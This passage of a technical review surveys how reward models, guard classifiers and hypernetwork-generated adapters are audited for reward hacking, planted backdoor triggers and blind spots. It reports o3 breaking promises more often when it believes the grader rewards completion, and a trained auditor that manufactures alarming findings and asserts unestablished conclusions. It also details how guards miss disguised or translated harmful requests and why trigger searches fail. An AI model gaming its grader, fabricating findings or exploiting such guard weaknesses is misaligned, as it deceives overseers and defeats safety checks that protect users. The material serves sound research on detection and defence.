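In cases of substitution, where the target finds a new trick, the reward model is at fault. It was already biased toward confidence, and the correction only made that bias more important. Developers therefore can't certify a corrected reward model on its own and then use it with any target.

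The same problem affects guard classifiers that developers use as a penalty during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach the target to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead send the weight updates from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also prevented hacks that the monitors had missed.

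### Targets that follow the grader

In the examples so far, the target has learned particular habits that a reward model overrates. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what its developers intend.

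The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then received the same task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

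They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior changed mostly in one direction, toward honesty. It broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, and almost stopped doing so after learning that the grader favored honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it predicted would earn a reward.

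Højmark and colleagues found a weaker form of the same trend in 14 coding tests, with harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users or developers. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, so training had not simply made it more responsive to documents. Training a model to cheat on tests had a larger effect. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

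The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an attempted replication, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the findings on o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

The method also helps to assign fault. Suppose a target bluffs after training against a reward model that favors confident answers. If the bluffing is a habit, it should continue after the target learns that the grader prefers caution, but if the target is reward-seeking, it should stop. Developers can correct a habit by fixing the reward model and retraining. Even a perfect reward model would not be enough to correct a reward-seeker, because the target would score perfectly during training and might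 behave differently when it believed that nobody was grading. In that case the fault lies in the target, even though reinforcement learning caused it.

### Why traits spread that nobody rewarded

Confidence and reward-seeking both became more common without any developer asking for them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

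change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose that 20% of a target's answers sound confident, and that these receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.5. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so the share of confident answers rises by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3 percentage points, in one round. The equation gives the same result whether confident answers are better or the reward model gives higher scores for confidence itself. If only 1% of answers sounded confident, the share would rise by just 0.2 points, so a rare trait can spread unnoticed for some time.

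The researchers first tested the equation on a simple simulated model whose reward depended only on the quality of an action. They added a trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with quality. As the equation predicts, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They then tested the equation on small language models.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) describes a related framework from Apollo Research and collaborators at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in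 the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

If training consists of 100 equally common kinds of task, each with its own shortcut, then each shortcut earns reward in 1% of training, while guessing what the grader wants earns reward in all of it. Variety in training tasks is the standard remedy for misgeneralization, but it can therefore also encourage reward-seeking. This argument is still mostly theoretical, and it does not establish how quickly any particular model would become a reward-seeker.

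The covariance is useful because an auditor can measure it before training has changed anything. The auditor can sample the target's answers, measure a list of traits and see which ones correlate with high reward. These correlations can change as the answers do, so the auditor needs to update them during the run.

### Controllers trained on a judge's score

We have to treat the second direction, in which the controller does the hacking, partly by analogy, because HyperSteer and Doc-to-LoRA were trained to reproduce example answers or a teacher's answers, with no judge scoring the results. A judge would score a steering network trained by reinforcement learning, and the network could raise its score either by improving the target's answers or by giving them more of the qualities the judge overrates. Making every answer sound confident might be an easy way for a steering vector to do the second.

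Automated auditors are a close parallel to learned controllers. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to uncover hidden behaviors in other models by questioning them. The auditor isn't strictly a learned controller, because it changes what its targets do only through its questions, but a judge rewarded it for what happened in its conversations with them.

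Two of the rewards failed. When the judge scored how concerning the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones, often by pressuring the target into a confession. When the reward depended only on whether the auditor had identified a planted behavior, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. In the first case, someone who read only the confession might have blamed the target.

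Rosu and Wang got better results when the judge compared two investigations of the same target, and when half of the training used harmless targets, which had nothing to find. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms, and the harmless targets were necessary to keep those rare. These targets also work like a swap test, because any problem reported in a target known to be clean must come from the auditor.

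A steering or editing network would need the same kind of training case, in which the target should be left unchanged. An auditor should check whether the network leaves such targets alone or makes unnecessary changes that the judge scores highly.

Auditing by optimization also applies to controllers, and can begin before any reinforcement learning. For a single request, the auditor generates n different edits, perhaps by rewording the request or adding small random changes to the vector, and applies each to the same frozen target. The judge picks the edit with the best result, and the auditor checks that result with a measure that played no part in the choice. If that measure falls as n grows, the judge overrates something that edits can produce, and training on its scores would probably teach the controller to produce it. The constants, and even the exact curve, need not match those Gao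 and colleagues found for answers.

After training, the auditor can compare edits from early and late versions of the controller, again on a fixed target. If the late version scores 20 points higher with the judge it trained on but only 2 points higher with expert raters on the same scale, most of the gain is specific to that judge. The bias-substitution theorem also applies here, since it covers any numerical score. After correcting the judge for one bias, developers need to rerun the controller's training and check the new edits on more than one target.

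Whether such a controller could become a reward-seeker probably depends on how it is built. A small network that turns an embedding into a vector has little capacity for beliefs about its judge, though it can exploit the judge without them. HyperSteer's network is a copy of most of a language model, and a larger version might represent its judge. To test this, an auditor could give two copies of the controller opposite documents about what the judge rewards and compare their edits for the same requests.

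## How can hidden triggers and blind spots in guard classifiers be found?

An auditor can easily count a guard classifier's errors on the prompts they try, but those prompts are unlikely to include a hidden trigger.

### From written rules to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first generation of guards. Developers start with written rules, called a constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Developers then have these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They add harmless requests from contractors and fine-tune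 a language model to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones.

A guard could do well on such data just by reacting to alarming words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight guard whose developers tried to prevent this by pairing harmful examples in each subcategory of their constitution with harmless requests that had the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Across seven public tests, the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers attribute most of the misses to wrong labels in the tests.

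Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the target's output. The second rescored the answer after every token and stopped it once the score passed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and chose the best one under a limit on false positives:

maximize over τ₁, τ₂: share of jailbreaks blocked, subject to: share of harmless prompts blocked ≤ limit

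One of the three limits allowed the guard to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations. A threshold chosen under such limits reflects only the jailbreaks and harmless prompts that the developers have collected, so a trigger that appears in neither set has no influence on it.

### Anthropic's published error rates

| System | Result against jailbreaks | Refusals |
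|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version, 2025 | Blocked over 95% of generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% without the guard | 0.38 points more than without the guard |
| January 2026 generation | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic |

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a set. According to Anthropic's announcement, one participant in a public demonstration in February 2025 found a universal jailbreak within a week.

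Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but the two figures are hard to compare. The 0.38% was a difference of 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a last-generation system on production traffic, where it refused 0.073%. Going from that rate to 0.05% is a drop of just under a third. The 0.05% also includes any correct refusals, so the guard's rate of wrong refusals may be lower.

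The evidence on robustness is similarly weak. If testers had found high-risk vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the older system, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

### Unfamiliar topics and languages

Guards can do much worse on prompts unlike those their developers had. A mild way to test for this is to leave a topic out of the training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard trained without four of the risk topics in a dataset. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. But the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts.

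Guards can do much worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on public prompts and on 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% (49 correct answers) on the new ones. Since only ten of the new prompts were harmless, the guard must have missed between 64% and 71% of the harmful ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, though Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

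In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported both kinds of error in 13 language settings. They extracted rules from regional AI regulations and policy documents, then generated requests that broke or respected each rule. For a harder set, they disguised unsafe requests as professional or bureaucratic inquiries and included safe requests that mentioned risky subjects for permitted purposes.

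| Guard | Unsafe requests missed, basic / harder | Safe requests blocked, basic / harder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 56% / 96% | 6% / 0% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 70% / 84% | 4% / 1% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 33% / 79% | 22% / 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 6% / 28% | 27% / 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 1% / 3% | 6% / 19% |

The last two guards received the relevant rule with each request, and Zhao and colleagues had trained BabelGuard on data from the same pipeline. The other guards applied their own general categories, so some of their misses may be correct under their developers' policies. The low false-positive rates on the harder set are also limited evidence of accuracy, because a guard that flags almost nothing will rarely flag a safe request.

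BabelSafe changes the rules and the language together. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) isolates the effect of language by translating only the user's request. It tests 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action, using 868 safe and 352 unsafe actions. As a control, it changes only the spacing in the request.

Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating requests into French changed verdicts 1.5 percentage points more often than the spacing control did, and translating them into Amharic changed verdicts 4.4 points more often. With requests in Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer of the unsafe actions, while Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 points more of the safe ones. The strongest models' verdicts barely changed, but a guard's verdicts can also be stable because it ignores the request.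 Gemini 3.8 Flash apparently did this, since it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the request entirely.

Averages hid some much larger effects. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps for one instruction, but 92% after the instruction was translated into Turkish. Nobody planted this fault, but it behaves much like a trigger, and an auditor would find it only by looking at the results for each instruction separately.

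### Searching for a planted trigger

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples can plant a trigger that standard robustness tests may miss. An auditor therefore has to search for such triggers deliberately.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a benchmark for such searches. It contains about 800 backdoored models, based on six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and a matched clean control for each configuration. The backdoors have four objectives:

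- **Refusal suppression:** the model complies with harmful requests.
- **Safety misclassification:** the model labels harmful prompts as safe.
- **Sentiment steering:** the model's answers become strongly negative.
- **Entity steering:** the model becomes negative about one particular person.

The misclassification models are the closest to guards. They are general language models that the researchers fine-tuned on fewer than 3,000 examples each to answer "safe" or "unsafe", whereas HaloGuard's developers assembled about 1.26 million prompts. Results on ToxScreen may therefore not fully apply to production guards.

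Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the model's weights, knows which behavior to look for and has prompts that measure it. The defender has no training data, no trusted reference model and no information about the trigger, and can't be sure that the model has one. An outside auditor with a downloaded model is in roughly this position. The clean controls are for evaluating the search methods and aren't available to the defender.

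The simplest method is a token look-up. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read text. The researchers assembled about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger and inserted each candidate t into about 150 held-out prompts. For a guard, the candidate's score is the share of harmful prompts that it gets through:

S(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ [guard labels xᵢ with t added as "safe"]

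The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of prompts. Candidates with unusually high scores are suspect. This requires no reference model, because the other tokens' scores serve as the baseline.

### How good is the look-up?

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, objective and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. Chance alone would put it first about once in 24,000 tries. For the classifiers, the results were mixed. The percentages below are for the strongest backdoor of each model:

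| Classifier based on | Harmful prompts labeled safe, without / with trigger | Result of the look-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 100% | Trigger stood out |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% / 100% | Ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also flipped the label |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14% / 100% | Ranked 23rd |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% / 15% | Backdoor had mostly failed to take hold |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% / 70% | Trigger stood out |
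| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% / 96% | Trigger stood out |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The OLMo classifier looks like a counterexample, since other tokens got harmful prompts through more often than its trigger did. For the Qwen classifier, ranking first is weak evidence that a token is the trigger, because the model may have learned to answer "safe" whenever it sees an extra token. If so, the auditor has found a serious fault but no evidence about which token the planter chose.

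An auditor should try a few dozen random tokens before starting a long search. If many of them flip the guard's label, the guard is unfit for use whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues similarly consider a model anomalous if almost any string can jailbreak it.

The look-up also had two advantages in the test that a real auditor would not have. It inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, and the trigger was always in the candidate pool. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular one-token trigger only 19% of the time. A trigger of several words would not be in a list of single tokens. The benchmark therefore shows that the score can often distinguish a trigger from other candidates, but it doesn't test how well an auditor could find one without these advantages.

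Weak triggers are hard to recognize even when they are in the pool. If every ordinary token let through 5% of harmful prompts on average, the highest rate among 24,000 tokens, each tested on 150 prompts, would still be about 13% by chance. The trigger in the Llama-3.1-8B classifier, at 15%, would hardly stand out.

### Why gradient search found other strings

An auditor can start with an arbitrary string, rather than a fixed list, and use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods. None ever recovered the trigger, and all three instead found generic adversarial strings, which produce the unwanted behavior without using the backdoor.

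The search stops at the first string that works, and apparently many do. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, only about one in 25,600 five-token strings contains a particular token. Like the search for reward-model biases, this search needs partial successes to guide it, and a trigger may not provide them. One of the three methods targeted the model's internal representation of refusal instead of its output, and it failed too.

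To separate triggers from generic strings, the researchers measured how strongly the model's internal signal for a behavior depended jointly on its input and its weights. Planted triggers tended to reduce this dependence, while most generic strings did not. Keeping only candidates that reduced it by at least 20% removed most false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper gives the cutoff as 30% elsewhere. The researchers also define the signal for refusal and sentiment, not for a "safe" label, so the filter needs testing on guards, with a cutoff chosen in advance.

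### What a search costs

A guard is cheap to search because it answers in one word, which a program can check. Suppose one GPU can make 1,000 such classifications per second. With 150 prompts per candidate and one fixed position, the costs are:

| Search | Candidates | Classifications | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, ToxScreen's pool | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| One token, full vocabulary | 128,000 | 19 million | 5 hours |
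| Two tokens, ToxScreen's pool | 576 million | 86 billion | 2.7 years |
| Two tokens, full vocabulary | 16 billion | 2.5 trillion | 78 years |

The auditor can save most of this time by dropping poor candidates early. For example, the auditor could test each pair of tokens on three prompts and continue to the other 147 only if the pair flips at least two labels. A trigger that works 80% of the time has a 90% chance of passing this screen, while a pair that flips 5% of labels has a 0.7% chance. The average number of classifications per pair falls from 150 to about four, and the full two-token search takes about two GPU-years, which is within a large laboratory's budget. Adding a third token would multiply that time by 128,000. No list of candidates could cover a trigger that depends on a long secret key, as in the proofs about undetectable backdoors.

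Searches with other objectives take longer because the model has to write a full answer and a judge has to read it. If that takes 100 times as long as a one-word verdict, the one-hour search takes about four days. For entity steering, Hughes and colleagues used a small open model as the judge in the look-up because calling Claude for every candidate would have been too expensive.

Some triggers are easier to find than their length suggests. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to various names for one American politician, the names of other politicians also set off the backdoor, in up to 97% of prompts, so a search would only need to find one of these names. The entity-steering trigger is harder to find because it is the subject of the conversation rather than an inserted token. A guard with a similar fault might let through any harmful request about a particular company.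 An auditor would have to vary the subjects of the test prompts, and could miss the fault if that company wasn't among them.

Backdoors can sometimes be detected without a list of candidate triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Hughes and colleagues point out that it assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

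### When there is no wrong label

The scanner was less complete on a task with variable outputs, where it recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code. Variable outputs are a bigger problem for controllers that produce vectors or weights. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a classifier's backdoor as a link between a trigger and a designated target class. Neural Cleanse, an early detector discussed in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), relies on this link. It looks for the smallest input change that moves examples into each class and flags a class if that change is unusually small. A hypernetwork has no classes to test this way, and the auditor doesn't know which of its possible edits the attacker wanted.

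One option is to apply each edit to the target and judge the answers, which requires a list of suspected behaviors and costs as much as the sentiment search or more. A cheaper first step would be to check whether a token pushes many different edits in the same direction. For contexts c₁ to cₙ, let Δᵢ be the edit with the token minus the edit without it, and compute:

R(t) = ‖Σᵢ Δᵢ‖ / Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖

If the token adds the same vector every time, R is 1. If it causes equally large changes in unrelated directions, R is about 1/√n, or 0.08 for 150 contexts. For LoRA adapters, the auditor should compare the products AB, because different pairs of matrices can produce the same weight update.

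Nobody seems to have tested this score on a backdoored hypernetwork, and it would certainly raise false alarms. For example, adding the word "French" to a steering request should push every edit in a similar direction, as the user wants. The score could still reduce 24,000 candidates to perhaps 100, and the auditor could then apply those edits and read the target's answers. The score would miss a trigger whose effect depended on the context.

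The look-up needs less adjustment for reward models. A token in the prompt can raise the scores of both answers equally without changing the model's preference, so the auditor should count how often a candidate token reverses the ranking. Learned optimizers are the hardest case, because gradients vary continuously and the auditor has no vocabulary to search.

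## Can a compromised controller be recognised from its edits?

A hypernetwork's edits are matrices, which an auditor can study without running the target or guessing a trigger. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022) showed in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* that a backdoored hypernetwork can pass its backdoor on to the small image classifiers it generates. Whether the generated weights reveal such a backdoor depends on where the trigger appears.

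If the trigger appears in the target's input x, the adapter carries a backdoor, and its weights differ from a clean adapter's even when the backdoor is inactive. The trigger can instead appear in the context c that the hypernetwork receives. The adapters for ordinary requests can then be clean, and examining them will not reveal the backdoor. Nearly all the evidence concerns backdoored adapters that researchers made by ordinary fine-tuning, without a hypernetwork.

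### Measuring the shape of an update

The auditor first multiplies out the adapter to get the update ΔW = αAB (many papers swap the letters and write BA). Any update of rank r is a sum of r simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece turns one direction v in the layer's input into one direction u in its output, and the singular value σ is the strength of that piece. Three numbers summarize the singular values:

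norm = √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

entropy = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, where πᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

The norm is the size of the update, and the concentration is the share of the strongest piece. Entropy is zero if there is only one piece and rises to ln r if all r pieces are equally strong.

For example, if A is the column (1, 1), B is the row (1, 2) and α = 1, their product is the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 2). This matrix has only one piece, because it stretches inputs along (1, 2) and turns inputs along (2, −1) into zero. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has two pieces, because it triples inputs along (1, 1) and leaves inputs along (1, −1) unchanged.

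| Rows of the update | Singular values | Norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3, 1 | 3.16 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| (1, 2), (1, 2) | 3.16, 0 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (4, 2), (2, 4) | 6, 2 | 6.32 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The first two updates contain the same four numbers, so they have the same norm, but the second is more concentrated. Doubling the first update doubles its norm without changing its concentration. A backdoor could therefore affect one of these statistics and not the other. Some researchers expect a backdoor to raise the concentration, because linking one trigger to one response is a simple rule that a single strong component could implement.

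### Two detectors with perfect scores

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five numbers for each of four attention matrices in one layer. These were the three above, the largest singular value, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the update are much larger than the rest. They trained a separate logistic regression on these 20 numbers for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they calibrated the detector on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones (with a planted backdoor), then tested it on 50 of each. The three detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

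With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate for one model could still be as high as about 6%. The test set also resembled the calibration set, since both used the same two triggers and the clean test adapters came from four of the eight calibration datasets. The researchers did not test attackers who know about the detector, larger shifts in the data, other architectures or other kinds of attack.

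In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a guard against prompt injection (malicious instructions in the text a model receives). For each adapter, Lelle computed the norm of the update in each of 196 matrices, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the adjusted norms. This standard deviation ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for four clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for 30 poisoned ones, so it separated the two groups perfectly.

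A useless statistic would be very unlikely to produce this result by chance, but four clean adapters are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean values and tested it on the same adapters. A fifth clean adapter made in the same way would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

The two studies reach different conclusions about what reveals a backdoor. The table shows the AUC of individual statistics, which is the probability that a statistic ranks a random poisoned adapter and a random clean one in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

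| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices examined | 4, all attention | 196, attention and feed-forward |
| Norm | 0.57–0.61 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Concentration | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81–0.92 |

Lelle concludes that the data decisively rule out a backdoor confined to a few strong directions. That may be too strong, since entropy was lower in Lelle's poisoned adapters too. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices, which probably explains some of their disagreement with Lelle. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning raised the norms of attention matrices by only 0.4% to 1.4%, compared with 1.9% to 2.9% for feed-forward matrices.

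### Weight statistics on other models

Lelle's statistic did much worse on a larger model. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B, its AUC fell to 0.65, and no other weight statistic exceeded 0.70. The effect of poisoning had become smaller than the ordinary variation among clean adapters:

| Target | Average shift from poisoning (10⁻⁶) | Standard deviation among clean adapters (10⁻⁶) | Ratio |
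|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.26 |

Most of the variation at 7B came from the random training seed. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic failed again, but four others, including the average norm, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because Lelle compared ten statistics, and even a useless one has a one-in-ten chance of perfectly separating two groups of three in one direction or the other.

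The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Setting a new threshold for each rank solved this, and an auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file.

The weights of larger models may still contain a usable signal, despite the failure at 7B. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a classifier, trained on adapter weights, that reached 98.3% to 100% accuracy on adapters for Llama-2-7B. But like the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, it needs labeled examples of poisoned adapters for training.

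### Running the edited model

Lelle also tested the adapters' behavior by putting 21 short phrases, one at a time, in front of malicious prompts and recording how often the guard let the prompts through. The results gave two scores, the average rate across phrases and the gap between the most effective phrase's rate and that average. When the list included phrases similar to the trigger, each score caught all 30 poisoned adapters, even with the trigger itself left out. Without similar phrases, the gap caught 25 and the average 26. The weight statistic caught every adapter that these tests missed.

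The behavioral test carried over to other models better than the weight statistics did. With the gap threshold of 0.025 set on the 1.5B model, it flagged all nine poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B and neither of the two clean ones. It did badly when the trigger was different and the list had no similar phrases. The gap was then between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one. The threshold would have flagged that clean adapter, which is the kind of error to expect after calibrating on only four. Like the trigger look-up for guards, the test depends on the auditor's list of candidates.

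An auditor can also check for a backdoor by running the model, without guessing the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes requests it refuses from requests it answers. Five backdoored adapters for Llama-3.1-8B shifted this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. The comparison included only one clean adapter, so it is unclear how far others would shift it. A hypernetwork that installs safety policies ought to shift it too, so a large shift from that controller would not be suspicious in itself.

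### Comparing an update with its purpose

An auditor who knows an edit's purpose can judge the edit by more than how unusual it looks. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to compare a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's. The script produced a one-page list of the tokens that the change affected most, with how often clean fine-tuning affected the same tokens. GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

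The target was a 270-million-parameter model that writes code, and the backdoor made its code send web requests to the wrong address. When fine-tuning had changed the weights of every layer, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the change correctly in all 40 cases. When the brief permitted the change, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. A rule based on the size of each line's unusualness score would have done poorly. In one backdoored model, a token from a web address revealed the backdoor, but its line scored 9.9, within the range of the top lines for clean models (5.8 to 14.2).

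Bulut's reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when it read the original page. The adapters changed only attention matrices, which left one of the page's two tables empty. When the page instead listed how each adapter changed the model's predictions on six ordinary tasks, the reviewer caught 41 of the 48. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues detected poisoned adapters from attention matrices alone, perhaps because their detector had 100 poisoned adapters per model to learn from, while Bulut's reviewer had none.

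This approach could suit hypernetworks, because every edit comes with a request that can serve as the brief. A review took about 12 seconds, and it wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean fully fine-tuned models. At that rate, a system that generated 100,000 adapters a day would produce about 2,200 false alarms, so the method is more practical for checking samples than every edit.

### Generated adapters have a different geometry

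Hypernetworks produce adapters that look very different from fine-tuned ones. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with ones they fine-tuned on the same passages, either to predict the text or to answer questions about it. They were looking for better ways to merge adapters, not for faults.

| Target and source of the adapters | Average norm | Average cosine between two adapters | Energy in the leading component |
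|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

A cosine of 1 means two adapters point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For the last column, the researchers flattened each adapter into one long vector, stacked the vectors for many passages, and calculated what share of their total squared length lies along a single direction. This describes the whole collection, so it doesn't show whether the singular values inside any one adapter are concentrated.

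The last two columns largely repeat the same finding. If n adapters have equal norms and every pair has the same cosine c, the leading component holds c + (1 − c)/n of the energy. For 500 adapters, this gives 88.8% for SHINE and 14.6% for Doc-to-LoRA, close to the measured values. The adapters from each hypernetwork share a part that is small for Doc-to-LoRA and dominant for SHINE.

These measurements suggest that a detector calibrated on fine-tuned adapters may misfire on generated ones, though no one seems to have tested this. On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised Lelle's statistic by about 4%, while Doc-to-LoRA's norms are five to nine times those of the fine-tuned adapters. A threshold on the norm could therefore flag every generated adapter, clean or not. The effect on detectors that use concentration or entropy is harder to predict, because those measures depend on the singular values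 inside each adapter.

The norm of a generated adapter is also partly a design choice. The hypernetwork in *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps every entry of A and B between −1 and 1, then multiplies their product by fixed constants, so no entry of the update can exceed 0.08. Making one of those constants ten times larger would raise the limit to 0.8, even if nobody had compromised the hypernetwork.

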